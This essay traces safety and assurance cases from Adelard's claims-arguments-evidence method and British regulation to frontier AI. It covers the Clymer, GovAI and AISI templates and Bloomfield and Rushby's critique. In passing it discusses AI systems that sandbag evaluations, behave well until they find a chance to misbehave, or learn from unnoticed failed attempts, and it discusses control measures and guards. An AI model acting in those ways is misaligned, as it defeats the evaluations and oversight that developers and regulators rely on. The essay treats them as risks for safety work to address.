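# Adelard's assurance-case tradition and safety cases for frontier AI

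## Safety cases and Adelard's method of claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for regarding a system as safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The company that runs a nuclear plant, an oil platform or a railway writes the case and is responsible for it, and a regulator or an independent assessor examines it. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any critical property, such as safety, security or reliability. The method developed mostly in Britain, where a small consultancy called Adelard did much of the work. AI researchers have since adopted it for the most capable AI models.

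Bloomfield and Bishop, both of Adelard, trace the usual definition of a safety case to a manual the firm published in 1998 in their paper *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010). The manual defines it as a body of recorded evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument" for the system's safety in one application and one environment, so a case for a kettle in a kitchen does not cover the same kettle in a nursery. At its core, a nuclear plant's safety case analyses the faults that could injure anyone on or off the site, then shows that the plant's engineering and procedures keep such events acceptably rare. In Britain, risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so an operator must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

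### From fixed rules to justification

In *Assurance Cases*, Adelard's Robert Stroud (2026) writes that until the mid-1970s British workplace safety relied on detailed rules accumulated over two centuries, most of them responses to past accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set a goal without prescribing how to meet it.

Bloomfield and Bishop identify three faults in fixed rules. An operator who has carried out every listed action has met its legal duty, so if an accident follows, the blame falls on the rules and whoever wrote them. Rules are also based on past experience, so they can be unsuitable or even create dangers in an industry whose technology keeps changing. Finally, they reflect the best practice of the time they were written, which may eventually stop a company from adopting something better. Under a goal, the operator must show that the system is safe,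 which Bloomfield and Bishop summarise as "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried".

Accounts of when the safety case began disagree, mainly because some date the licensing law on which nuclear safety cases rest and others date the safety case's arrival offshore. *Regulatory reform*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces it to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 and adds that the 1974 Act does not itself require a safety case. Under current guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a plant licensed under the 1965 Act needs an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Stroud instead traces the safety case to Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha, the North Sea platform where a fire killed 167 people in 1988. Offshore operators now have to submit a case showing that they have identified the major accident hazards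 and brought the risks down to ALARP. From there, the safety case became normal across British regulated industry. By 1998, when Bishop and Bloomfield surveyed the field in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear plants all needed explicit safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) adds cars, aviation and medicine.

Neither date is related to structured argument. Early safety cases were long prose documents, and until software changed this, reviewers often had to search them for the reasoning.

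### Adelard and its notation

In the 1980s Britain was planning Sizewell B, an American-type reactor whose protection system relied on computers. Software is hard to justify by the usual means because it does not wear out as a valve does, and testing can support only modest claims about it. Bloomfield and Bishop put the practical limit at about one failure in 10,000 demands. An engineer who wants to claim greater reliability has to combine tests with other evidence, such as mathematical proof or analysis of the code, and explain why the combination is enough.

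Bloomfield and Bishop trace their method to their involvement, with their colleague Froome, at the time of the Sizewell B inquiry. Adelard has been in business since 1987, according to *Security Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, 2019). Bloomfield is one of its founders and also a professor at City, University of London. The firm was still a limited liability partnership in February 2021, when *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, 2021) presented the newest version of the method. It has since become part of NCC Group, a British cyber-security company.

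Adelard first wrote the ideas down in a European research project called SHIP, and a British nuclear research programme then took them up. Adelard also drafted the safety-case requirements in the Ministry of Defence's standards. In 1997, one of these became the first standard to require a safety case for software. The Adelard Safety Case Development manual (ASCAD) followed in 1998. The firm went on to sell ASCE, a software tool for drawing and maintaining safety cases, which it described in 2010 as the most widely deployed tool of its kind.

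The notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the cut-out switches the heater off when the kettle is dry". Evidence is a test report, an analysis or a record of past use. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, should persuade anyone of the larger claim. The result looks like a tree, with the top-level claim at the root. CAE resembles the scheme of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 described everyday reasoning as a claim, its grounds and a "warrant" joining them. Bloomfield and Bishop say they arrived at their scheme somewhat independently.

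The University of York produced the other main notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the same years. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, York's researchers first tried to apply Toulmin's approach directly, but industrial users wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so they combined it with methods for breaking engineering goals into smaller ones. GSN is now the more common notation. The differences between the two are more a matter of taste than of logic. GSN puts more of the argument into the diagram, whereas Adelard's engineers think context and assumptions are too complicated for boxes and arrows and belong in accompanying prose.

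By 2010 Bloomfield and Bishop were openly critical of how engineers used either notation. Engineers broke claims into smaller ones informally, seldom wrote the argument out, and had little guidance on which claims to make. Adelard had therefore gone through many real safety cases and found only a handful of ways of splitting a claim. One could state each way rigorously, provided one added a "side-condition" under which the smaller claims establish the larger one. The team used a theorem prover to check that the scheme was sound.

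This had led to five building blocks by 2014. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues describe them in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* as a deliberately restricted set of argument fragments that helps to separate deductive steps, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, where they only make it likely. The blocks are the basis of Assurance 2.0, the stricter form of CAE that Bloomfield developed with John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International.

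### A kettle in five blocks

In a safety case for an electric kettle, the top-level claim could be that the kettle is adequately safe for boiling water in a home kitchen. The numbers in this example are invented, and the definitions of the blocks are Stroud's.

1. Concretion gives some part of a claim a more precise meaning. "Adequately safe" becomes: the chance that a kettle seriously injures someone is at most 10 in a million per year of use.
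2. Decomposition divides a claim into parts. The kettle could injure someone by overheating, by electric shock or by scalding, so the maker claims at most 4 in a million for overheating, 3 for shock and 3 for scalding.
3. Calculation derives one value from others. People switch the kettle on dry at most twice a year, the cut-out fails at most once in 1,000 such occasions, and a backup fuse fails at most once in 1,000 of the occasions that need it. Two times 1/1,000 times 1/1,000 is 2 in a million, inside the limit of 4.
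4. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. The maker cannot boil every kettle dry before selling it, so a claim about the cut-outs on sale gives way to a claim about those in a test batch.
5. Evidence incorporation attaches a claim to a record. A laboratory ran the batch dry 5,000 times and the cut-out worked every time.

The laboratory's record of 5,000 trials without a failure does not by itself establish that the cut-out fails at most once in 1,000 times. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate what the evidence is from what it means, and ask for a further substitution block between the two. Here the justification for that step is statistical. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance of 5,000 trials without a failure. This support is strong but still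 inductive, and Assurance 2.0 requires the safety case's author to flag the step as inductive.

Even if all three smaller claims in the decomposition are true, the kettle might still exceed its limit of 10 in a million, because it might injure people in some fourth way. Assurance 2.0 closes this gap with a side-claim that overheating, shock and scalding are the only ways in which this kettle can seriously injure anyone. The conclusion then follows by adding the three limits together. But the side-claim needs its own support from a hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which a system could lead to harm in its setting. If the analysis finds that the lining sheds something poisonous into the water, the side-claim is false and the case fails, however good the work on the other three branches. The maker must then change the lining, or add a fourth branch and tighten the other limits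 so that the total stays within 10 in a million.

A defeater is a recorded doubt about any part of a case. A reviewer of the kettle might attach one to the calculation, because multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the fuse is no more likely to fail when the cut-out has failed, and limescale could slow both. If limescale disabled both devices on one dry boil in 10,000, the risk of overheating would be 200 in a million per year, fifty times the limit. The maker replies with drawings that show the fuse outside the water chamber, where scale does not form, and with a new series of tests on heavily scaled kettles whose cut-outs the laboratory has disabled, in which the fuse blows every time. The doubt stays in the file with its refutation, so the next reviewer does not have to start over.

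If the fuse had failed, the maker would have had to redesign the kettle or record the doubt as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept only negligible remaining risks. They require a finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

### How much a test is worth

For evidence, Assurance 2.0 adds confirmation measures, which put a number on how strongly a result supports a claim. Write C for the claim, E for the evidence and P for probability. Bloomfield and Rushby cite two measures:

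- Good's measure is log [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)]. It compares how expected the result is if the claim is true with how expected it is if the claim is false.
- Keynes's measure is log [P(C given E) / P(C)]. It compares belief in the claim after the result with belief before it.

Suppose the claim is that the cut-out is sound, and two tests are available. A sound cut-out passes either test with probability 0.9. A faulty one passes the quick bench test with probability 0.6 and the dry-boil test with probability 0.05. The table starts from even odds and uses base-10 logarithms.

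| A pass in | P(E given C) | P(E given not-C) | Good's measure | Belief in C afterwards | Keynes's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Dry-boil test | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

A good cut-out is equally likely to pass either test. The tests differ in how often a bad one would pass too, and an engineer who expects good news is apt to overlook that. The two measures can also diverge. If the reviewers were already 90 per cent sure, a pass in the dry-boil test would take them to 99.4 per cent. Keynes's measure would drop to 0.04 because their confidence had little room to rise, while Good's would stay at 1.26.

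The weak point is the source of the probabilities. In 2010, Bloomfield and Bishop listed extracting probabilities from experts among the difficult problems, and it is hard to see how anyone could give a precise figure for the chance that a system passes a test despite a fault nobody has thought of.

Combining several pieces of evidence is harder still. Nuclear engineers like to rest a case on two "legs", one based on the quality of the manufacturer's process and the other on independent checks of the product. No technique may count towards both. Bloomfield and Bishop report that if each leg alone leaves 10 per cent doubt, the two doubts cannot be multiplied to give 1 per cent, because the legs do not fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby call the available methods for computing confidence in a whole case fairly weak, and use them mostly to decide where to focus effort.

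### Paper safety and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Charles Haddon-Cave had led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009, and its harshest criticism was of the aircraft's safety case.

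The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that that case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, and he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his explanation that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a matter of ticking boxes. He also found that a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases were bureaucratically long, used obscure language and failed to concentrate on major hazards. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* takes its title from his verdict that the military regime had bred a culture of paper safety at the expense of real safety.

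The complaint persists. In June 2026, the nuclear regulator ONR announced shorter guidance in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*. The guidance should help operators return safety cases to their original purpose as documents people use to run a plant, rather than ones that exist mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is flawed. She advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy, and this led her to write a critical paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She later summarized her objections on a mailing list for safety engineers (Leveson, 2014). She argued that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers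 have the same bias. She also argued that regulators cannot be expert in every kind of argument a company might invent. She described a European regulator who accepted probabilistic arguments because the systems had grown too complex for his staff to understand, but who had no answer when she asked how they could then tell whether the probabilities were right.

A safety-case regime also needs enough trained regulators. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff regulating 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She expected that a safety-case regime in the United States would decay until there was no effective oversight.

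Tracy White, an engineer who worked under such a regime, replied in the same exchange that fixed rules also allow an empty argument, that the system is safe because we did x, y and z. Nobody has to explain why those steps are enough for the particular project, White argued, while a safety case at least requires an explanation. White is right that a safety case requires this on paper, but the Nimrod safety case was subject to the same requirement and was still worthless.

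There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Reportable accidents in Britain's offshore industry fell by more than three quarters in the decade or so after the Cullen inquiry, but the industry also made other changes after losing 167 people, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Leveson pointed out that Britain's good record on occupational safety began at least a century before safety cases, and that civil aviation, which has some of the best accident figures anywhere, relies on prescriptive regulation. She had also written that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called that a "bold statement" and thought it was why her paper had drawn particular attention. Comparing whole industries seems a poor way to settle the question either way, since drilling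 for oil and flying passengers differ in far more than how they are regulated. Leveson asked for a scientific comparison of the two kinds of regulation.

Assurance 2.0 partly answers these objections. Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly propose defeaters and confirmation measures to counter complacency and confirmation bias, and a Nimrod team required to record and answer its doubts would have found it harder to write "safe anyway". They also want standards bodies to publish pre-checked "theories", which are reusable arguments for particular techniques, so that engineers could assemble much of a case from them. That could ease the problem of expertise, because a regulator would mostly have to judge whether a known argument fits. But Assurance 2.0 probably increases the demand on staff, since one person has to look for defeaters and another has to check the answers.

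A team that believes in its product can list weak doubts and refute them all. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) offers only a hypothesis that searching for defeaters builds understanding. He had two AI chatbots propose defeaters for an engineering project's report. From the overlap between their lists, he estimated that about 40 recorded defeaters implied some 70 in all, much as biologists estimate a fish population from tagged fish. He did not take the figure seriously. A more telling result was that the chatbots found the general class of the defeater he considered most important but missed the defeater itself. He also warned that almost anything can count as a defeater, and that long lists can bury the key issues and displace thinking. He ended his talk by calling for shared test cases and benchmarks.

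## How AI researchers took up safety cases, 2023 to 2025

AI researchers took up safety cases because their earlier demands had been vague. In 2023 several groups called on companies to show that their most capable models were safe, without saying what would count as showing it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed risk assessments "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability". These evaluations check whether a model could, for instance, help someone design a biochemical weapon, and whether it reliably does what its developer intends. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 98 per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model, but Anderljung's group admitted that much about the standards remained to be worked out. Even if a company ran every test and published every score, readers would still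 have to guess why those scores meant that the model was safe.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues released *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in 2023, and in the version that *Science* published in May 2024 they call for safety cases by name. They argue that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, because a model that fails in the laboratory may succeed in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. They also doubt that governments can quickly hire enough experts to find every problem. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to carry the burden of proof, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do, while governments set the risk thresholds, have experts check the cases and hold developers liable for false claims. They expected this to appeal even to people who think AI will stay weak, since it is easy to show that a weak system is safe.

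### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues tried to supply the detail in *Safety Cases*. They define a safety case more narrowly than engineers do, as a rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer estimates the probability of a catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period before the case needs renewing, and shows that it falls below a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent.

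The developer builds the case in six steps:

1. Define the "macrosystem" and the decision. The macrosystem is everything the company wants to deploy, including all copies of the model, the surrounding software and the staff who review its output.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" becomes a set of narrower claims, such as that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) never leave the company's servers.
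3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one copy of the model and the filter that checks its output.
5. Assess the risk that any subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess the risk that subsystems cause one together, for example by launching many cyberattacks at the same moment.

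Clymer and colleagues reject the obvious calculation for step 5, which gives each of n subsystems an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a million copies and a one-in-a-million chance each, the total would be 63 per cent. They reject this model partly because a company that catches one copy in a serious attempt will do something about the others. If the company withdraws every copy the first time it catches one, a catastrophe requires an attempt to succeed before the company catches any. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the company catches it with probability c, the chance of that is s / (s + c).

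Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance that any copy makes a competent attempt during the window, and that s is 1 per cent and c is 49 per cent. An attempt then succeeds before one is caught in 2 per cent of cases, so the total risk is 5 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, which equals the example threshold. The formula treats attempts as independent, but Clymer and colleagues point out that a system may learn from a failed attempt that goes unnoticed. The 5 per cent seems even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the system is disposed to do as well as what it can do.

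Clymer and colleagues offer four kinds of argument for believing such figures. They compare the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. Someone could believe the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, because he is honest, or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety.

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions on it.
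- **Control:** the system could not cause the catastrophe given the restrictions its developer has placed around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. This is hard to establish because conditions after release differ from those in testing, and because a system might behave well only until it finds a good opportunity to misbehave.
- **Deference:** AI advisers vouch for the system, and the developer has shown that these advisers are honest and judge at least as well as human experts.

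Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the arguments in that order as AI grows stronger. Inability is the easiest to argue, but developers will need the harder arguments once a system can do any of the dangerous things on the list. A system able to do half the cognitive work of a large economy could probably do some of them. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and how well each would work for much more powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

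Clymer and colleagues also cite critics of safety cases, including Leveson, who complained that reviewers overlook what a case leaves out, and Haddon-Cave, who proposed after the Nimrod inquiry that "risk cases" replace safety cases. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both. Outside experts would write a risk case, in effect a counter-case, and the regulator would decide after reading the two together. This goes further than asking a company to list its own defeaters, because the people looking for faults do not work for the company. It also costs more, and the group wants regulators to fund these experts so that the risk case gets at least as much effort as the safety case.

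Two of the group, Clymer and Krueger, also worked on *Affirmative safety* (June 2024). It adds evidence about the company itself, such as its information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

### Safety cases or fixed rules

In October 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, considered whether companies and governments should use safety cases for AI at all. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a case into four components:

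- The scope states which system the case covers and under what conditions. In their sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model online. The case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, after which the company must write a new one.
- The objectives state what "safe enough" means. Their sample objective is a probability below 10^-7 per year, or one in ten million, of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
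- The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence includes test results, expert judgements, forecasts and records of company procedures.

For a deployment window of one year, Clymer's example of 0.1 per cent is 10,000 times as high as the sample objective, for disasters of roughly the same size. Both figures are only illustrations, but a gap that wide suggests there was little agreement about the top-level claim.

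By then several companies had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set limits on dangerous capabilities and list the precautions the company will take if a model crosses one. Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case must explain why a model below the limit is safe enough to release, as well as confirm that the model stayed below it.

Buhl and colleagues' comparison of safety cases with fixed rules resembles Bloomfield and Bishop's from 2010. Nobody yet knows which precautions reliably make an AI model safe, so a regulator would struggle to write good rules, and they would soon be out of date. A safety case leaves the choice of method to the developer, who usually knows more about the system. But outsiders can read rules and check compliance, regulators can enforce them consistently, and rules usually cost companies less. Buhl and colleagues could not say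 which approach would be easier to game, leave a regulator more exposed to industry influence, or cost the regulator more.

They favor safety cases for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, the companies have most of the expertise, and the few companies involved can afford the work. Regulators could later turn what they learn into rules for models behind the frontier. But a regulator that lacks the expertise to write rules may also be unable to judge a safety case, which was the problem with the European regulator Leveson described.

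Buhl and colleagues describe several obstacles to using safety cases for frontier AI. Reviewers need enough skill, time and independence, and there are hardly any outside organisations able to help them. There is no agreed method for writing a frontier AI safety case, and experts disagree about how much the existing tests establish. No one yet knows how to assure the safety of a system with seriously dangerous capabilities. They warn that if these problems persist, the conclusions of safety cases could be "unreliable, biased, and overly relied upon".

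They still want companies to start writing safety cases, because the method would improve with practice. They add that nobody should deploy a dangerous system if nobody can write an adequate case for it. That seems right, provided the reviewers can recognise an inadequate case. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, and they rely instead on the favourable opinion of practitioners, who have a stake in the method.

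### The British research programme

Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had already begun researching safety cases. In August 2024, it set out its plans in *Safety cases at AISI*. It said full safety cases were not yet possible for models significantly more advanced than those of the day, particularly for risks such as loss of human control. Its researchers would instead write "sketches", guessing at the details of one safety method and the evidence it would need. Two frontier AI companies had agreed to collaborate, along with GovAI and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

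AISI acknowledged in the plan that a sketch has to assume the results of experiments that nobody has run. Some of the sketch's evidence will be negative, such as the failure of a red team (a group hired to break the safety measures). That failure is useful evidence only if the developer can show that the team was skilled and had good reason to try. AISI was also unsure how much formal structure would help, since most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments.

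The programme's first detailed template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), was written with GovAI and appeared in November 2024. It covers cyberattacks because researchers understood their near-term risks fairly well, and it argues from inability because that was the simplest argument to make. The template concerns a hypothetical model and runs as follows.

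1. **Top-level claim.** The complete case would claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. The template develops only the branch for cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" without a number, because they think nobody could reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk and a figure would suggest false rigour.
2. **Risk models.** The argument first divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spare, uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional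 experience.
3. **Proxy tasks.** Nobody can test this on a real power station, so the developer substitutes exercises in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and the other tests exploiting them. The pass mark should come from experiments with people. If apprentices with only an internet search solved 40 per cent of the tasks (an invented figure), a score of 40 per cent would mark the apprentice's level.
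4. **Evaluation settings.** The model can attempt the tasks automatically, with a human evaluator giving hints, or as an assistant to human volunteers. The last resembles the risk model most closely but is expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as criminals.
5. **Results.** The developer reports that the scores stayed below the pass mark in every setting. It must also show that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability, with good prompts, extra software tools and further training on examples of successful attacks, and that the model was not "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly.

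Dividing attacks into conventional and novel covers every attack by definition, but it leaves the hardest problem in the novel branch. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the case and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters for this argument: harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer also cannot withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download.

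AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a shorter account of the same work, says the argument is good enough for systems with low capabilities. Confidence should fall as scores approach the pass mark, because small errors in the tests or the mark begin to matter. A stronger system would need a further argument about safeguards, and a full case would also cover matters such as the company's safety culture and staff training.

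The institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, then made a more general case for the method. *Safety Cases* (2025), by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argued that safety cases could help companies carry out the AI safety commitments they had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, says that researchers do not yet know such basic things as how to word the top-level claim, which notation suits AI best or how to put a number on confidence in an argument. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described adoption as limited and the method's suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

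### What came with the notation

The reference lists show that Adelard's work reached AI researchers indirectly. Clymer and colleagues cite nothing by Adelard or Bloomfield. They used GSN, which they took to be the British standard, and modelled their six steps on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They learned which industries use safety cases from a study written for healthcare.

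GovAI took its definition of a safety case from a 2007 Ministry of Defence standard and much of its account of the benefits from reviews for the health sector. It relied on Tim Kelly of York, one of the researchers behind GSN, for the components of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues cite Adelard's manual in a footnote, where they explain that CAE uses the word "argument" differently and that they follow GSN. They cite Bloomfield's papers on defeaters, templates and uncertainty in passing.

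Some of Adelard's influence may have come through the ministry, whose safety-case requirements the firm had drafted. The ministry's definition of a safety case, which AISI also quotes, is close to Adelard's 1998 definition. The main change is that it begins with a structured argument rather than a body of evidence.

Only the cyber template borrows directly from Adelard's work. Goemans and colleagues took CAE from a 2014 paper on its building blocks by Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova, and they thank Bloomfield for his comments. Safety case templates that he and others wrote for autonomous vehicles in 2021 also influenced the structure. Goemans and colleagues say they chose CAE because its diagrams are simpler than GSN's and so easier for newcomers to read. The table compares the template with Assurance 2.0, the form the method had taken by 2024.

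| Part of the method | What the cyber template does with it |
|---|---|
| Five building blocks | Relies mainly on two, decomposition and substitution |
| Side-claims | Adds one at each step, but leaves three without evidence |
| Defeaters | Lists them and suggests some remedies, but resolves none |
| Hazard analysis | Mentions two standard techniques and applies neither |
| Confirmation measures | Has none, and treats every claim as simply true or false |

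The side-claims are the most valuable part of the borrowed method. With them, the developer has to state assumptions that a list of test scores leaves out, such as that the proxy tasks represent real attacks. One of the three side-claims without evidence is true by definition, since every attack is either conventional or novel. Another is that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important ways a score could understate a model's ability. This is like assuming in the kettle's safety case that overheating, shock and scalding are the only dangers, without looking for a fourth.

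A confirmation measure would have been useful here. Suppose a harmless model scores below the pass mark 95 per cent of the time. Good's measure for a low score is only 0.28 if careless evaluators would also get one from half of all dangerous models, but it rises to 1.28 if thorough evaluators would get one from just 5 per cent of them. The template addresses the worry about careless evaluation in words, and Goemans and colleagues leave probabilities for claims to later research.

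Holding an openly labelled proof of concept to the standard of a finished case would be unfair. The omissions also reflect Goemans and colleagues' view that the wider safety-case literature offered only a foundation and would not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. Later researchers could build on AI papers instead. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, cites Clymer's group, GovAI, the cyber template and Hilton's paper.

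The most important omission is a hazard analysis. Goemans and colleagues took their risk models mainly from one earlier report on the theft of AI models and from AISI's advice, without a systematic search of their own. At the end, they ask how a developer could know that it had identified every relevant risk model, and they call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

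## What safety engineers object to

At an AISI conference in Berkeley in November 2024, the month the cyber template appeared, Bloomfield and Rushby raised the missing hazard analysis as one of their main complaints. They introduced themselves as "neither AI researchers nor developers" and said they assure software for systems such as aircraft flight control. They described in eight simplified steps how engineers work on such systems, using an autopilot as the main example.

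1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the world the system will work in, including the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail.
2. **System requirements.** They state what effect the system must have on that world, such as holding the aircraft's altitude within a set range, without saying how.
3. **Hazard analysis.** They search for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody commanded it.
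4. **Safety requirements.** They limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.
5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own, as when a fire suppression system fails, so the engineers repeat the process until it settles.
6. **System specification.** They write down how the system will work.
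7. **Implementation and verification.** They build the system and show that it satisfies the safety requirements.
8. **Assurance case.** They argue that all this work, as they actually did it, justifies the top-level claim.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no failure at step 7 has caused an accident to a modern aircraft, even though the checks there are mostly basic ones such as code reviews and tests. They attribute all the failures behind such accidents to step 5, and sometimes also to earlier steps or the organisation. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The engineers had not dealt with how likely and dangerous such a fault was.

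Bloomfield and Rushby examined AI safety frameworks from companies and governments. These frameworks relied on weak tests of the model and on adjusting it when it did badly. They neglected steps 3, 5 and 8, which Bloomfield and Rushby considered the most important, difficult and failure-prone. Even "Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 research proposal that the two thought better than the rest, covered only steps 1, 4 and 7. They also complained that the companies' commitments at the Seoul summit concentrated on malicious users of hypothetical future systems, and that nobody had explained the choice of those dangers. Even without malicious users, AI that is merely "fairly good" could do great harm through lost jobs, worse work and a flood of mediocre information.

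Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their process is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The first five steps require a known setting, but the developer of such a model does not know what its customers will build. The next two require somebody to understand how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest taking some representative applications through all eight steps and borrowing the nuclear industry's idea of "design basis events". These are the worst credible events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and using them saves engineers from listing every lesser one. They admit that it may be difficult to find a set of such events that covers enough for AI.

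In March 2026 Adelard completed two reports on AI for the nuclear regulator, which published them together as ONR-RRR-133. One of them, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), makes it harder to blame AI researchers alone for the gap. It calls for more research into effective hazard analysis for AI, starting with a theoretical exercise and a list of typical AI failures to prompt the analysts. Adelard first drew up the route map in 2021, and five years later it judged that the nuclear industry was still in the early stages of the first phase. The engineers were therefore recommending a practice whose methods they had not yet adapted to AI. Developers could still attempt an imperfect version with the standard techniques that Goemans and colleagues mentioned.

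### Safe AI or the safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, because that is where the hazards are. The American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By the same reasoning, nobody can say whether a language model is safe before knowing what people will connect it to, since a wrong number that does no harm in a pub quiz could kill someone in a chemical plant.

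A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, went further and urged engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". They consider it intractable to align an opaque model, or make it reliably want or do what people intend. They argue that further training suppresses harmful output imperfectly because a model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. In their 2024 paper, they had compared relying on adjustments to the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They would treat the AI as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards, separate components that check its output or keep the whole system within safe limits. Nuclear engineers similarly monitor a reactor core through a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without modelling everything inside it.

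A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that checking is often not easier for general-purpose assistants used for research, programming and correspondence, because correct answers are hard to specify. The guard may then have to be an AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby want such a checker to differ from the system it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable, but showing that an AI checker is reliable raises the original difficulty again. AI researchers had already reached a similar idea in a different way, in the control argument that Clymer's group described.

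The position paper is weakest on the future of AI. It predicts that human-level AI is a long way off and dismisses attention to existential risk as a distraction. AI's progress since October 2025 has made that prediction look poor, and a guard that can contain a fairly capable system may not contain a much more capable one. But the case for guards does not depend on the prediction, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say an existential threat would demand "massive assurance" even if it were unlikely.

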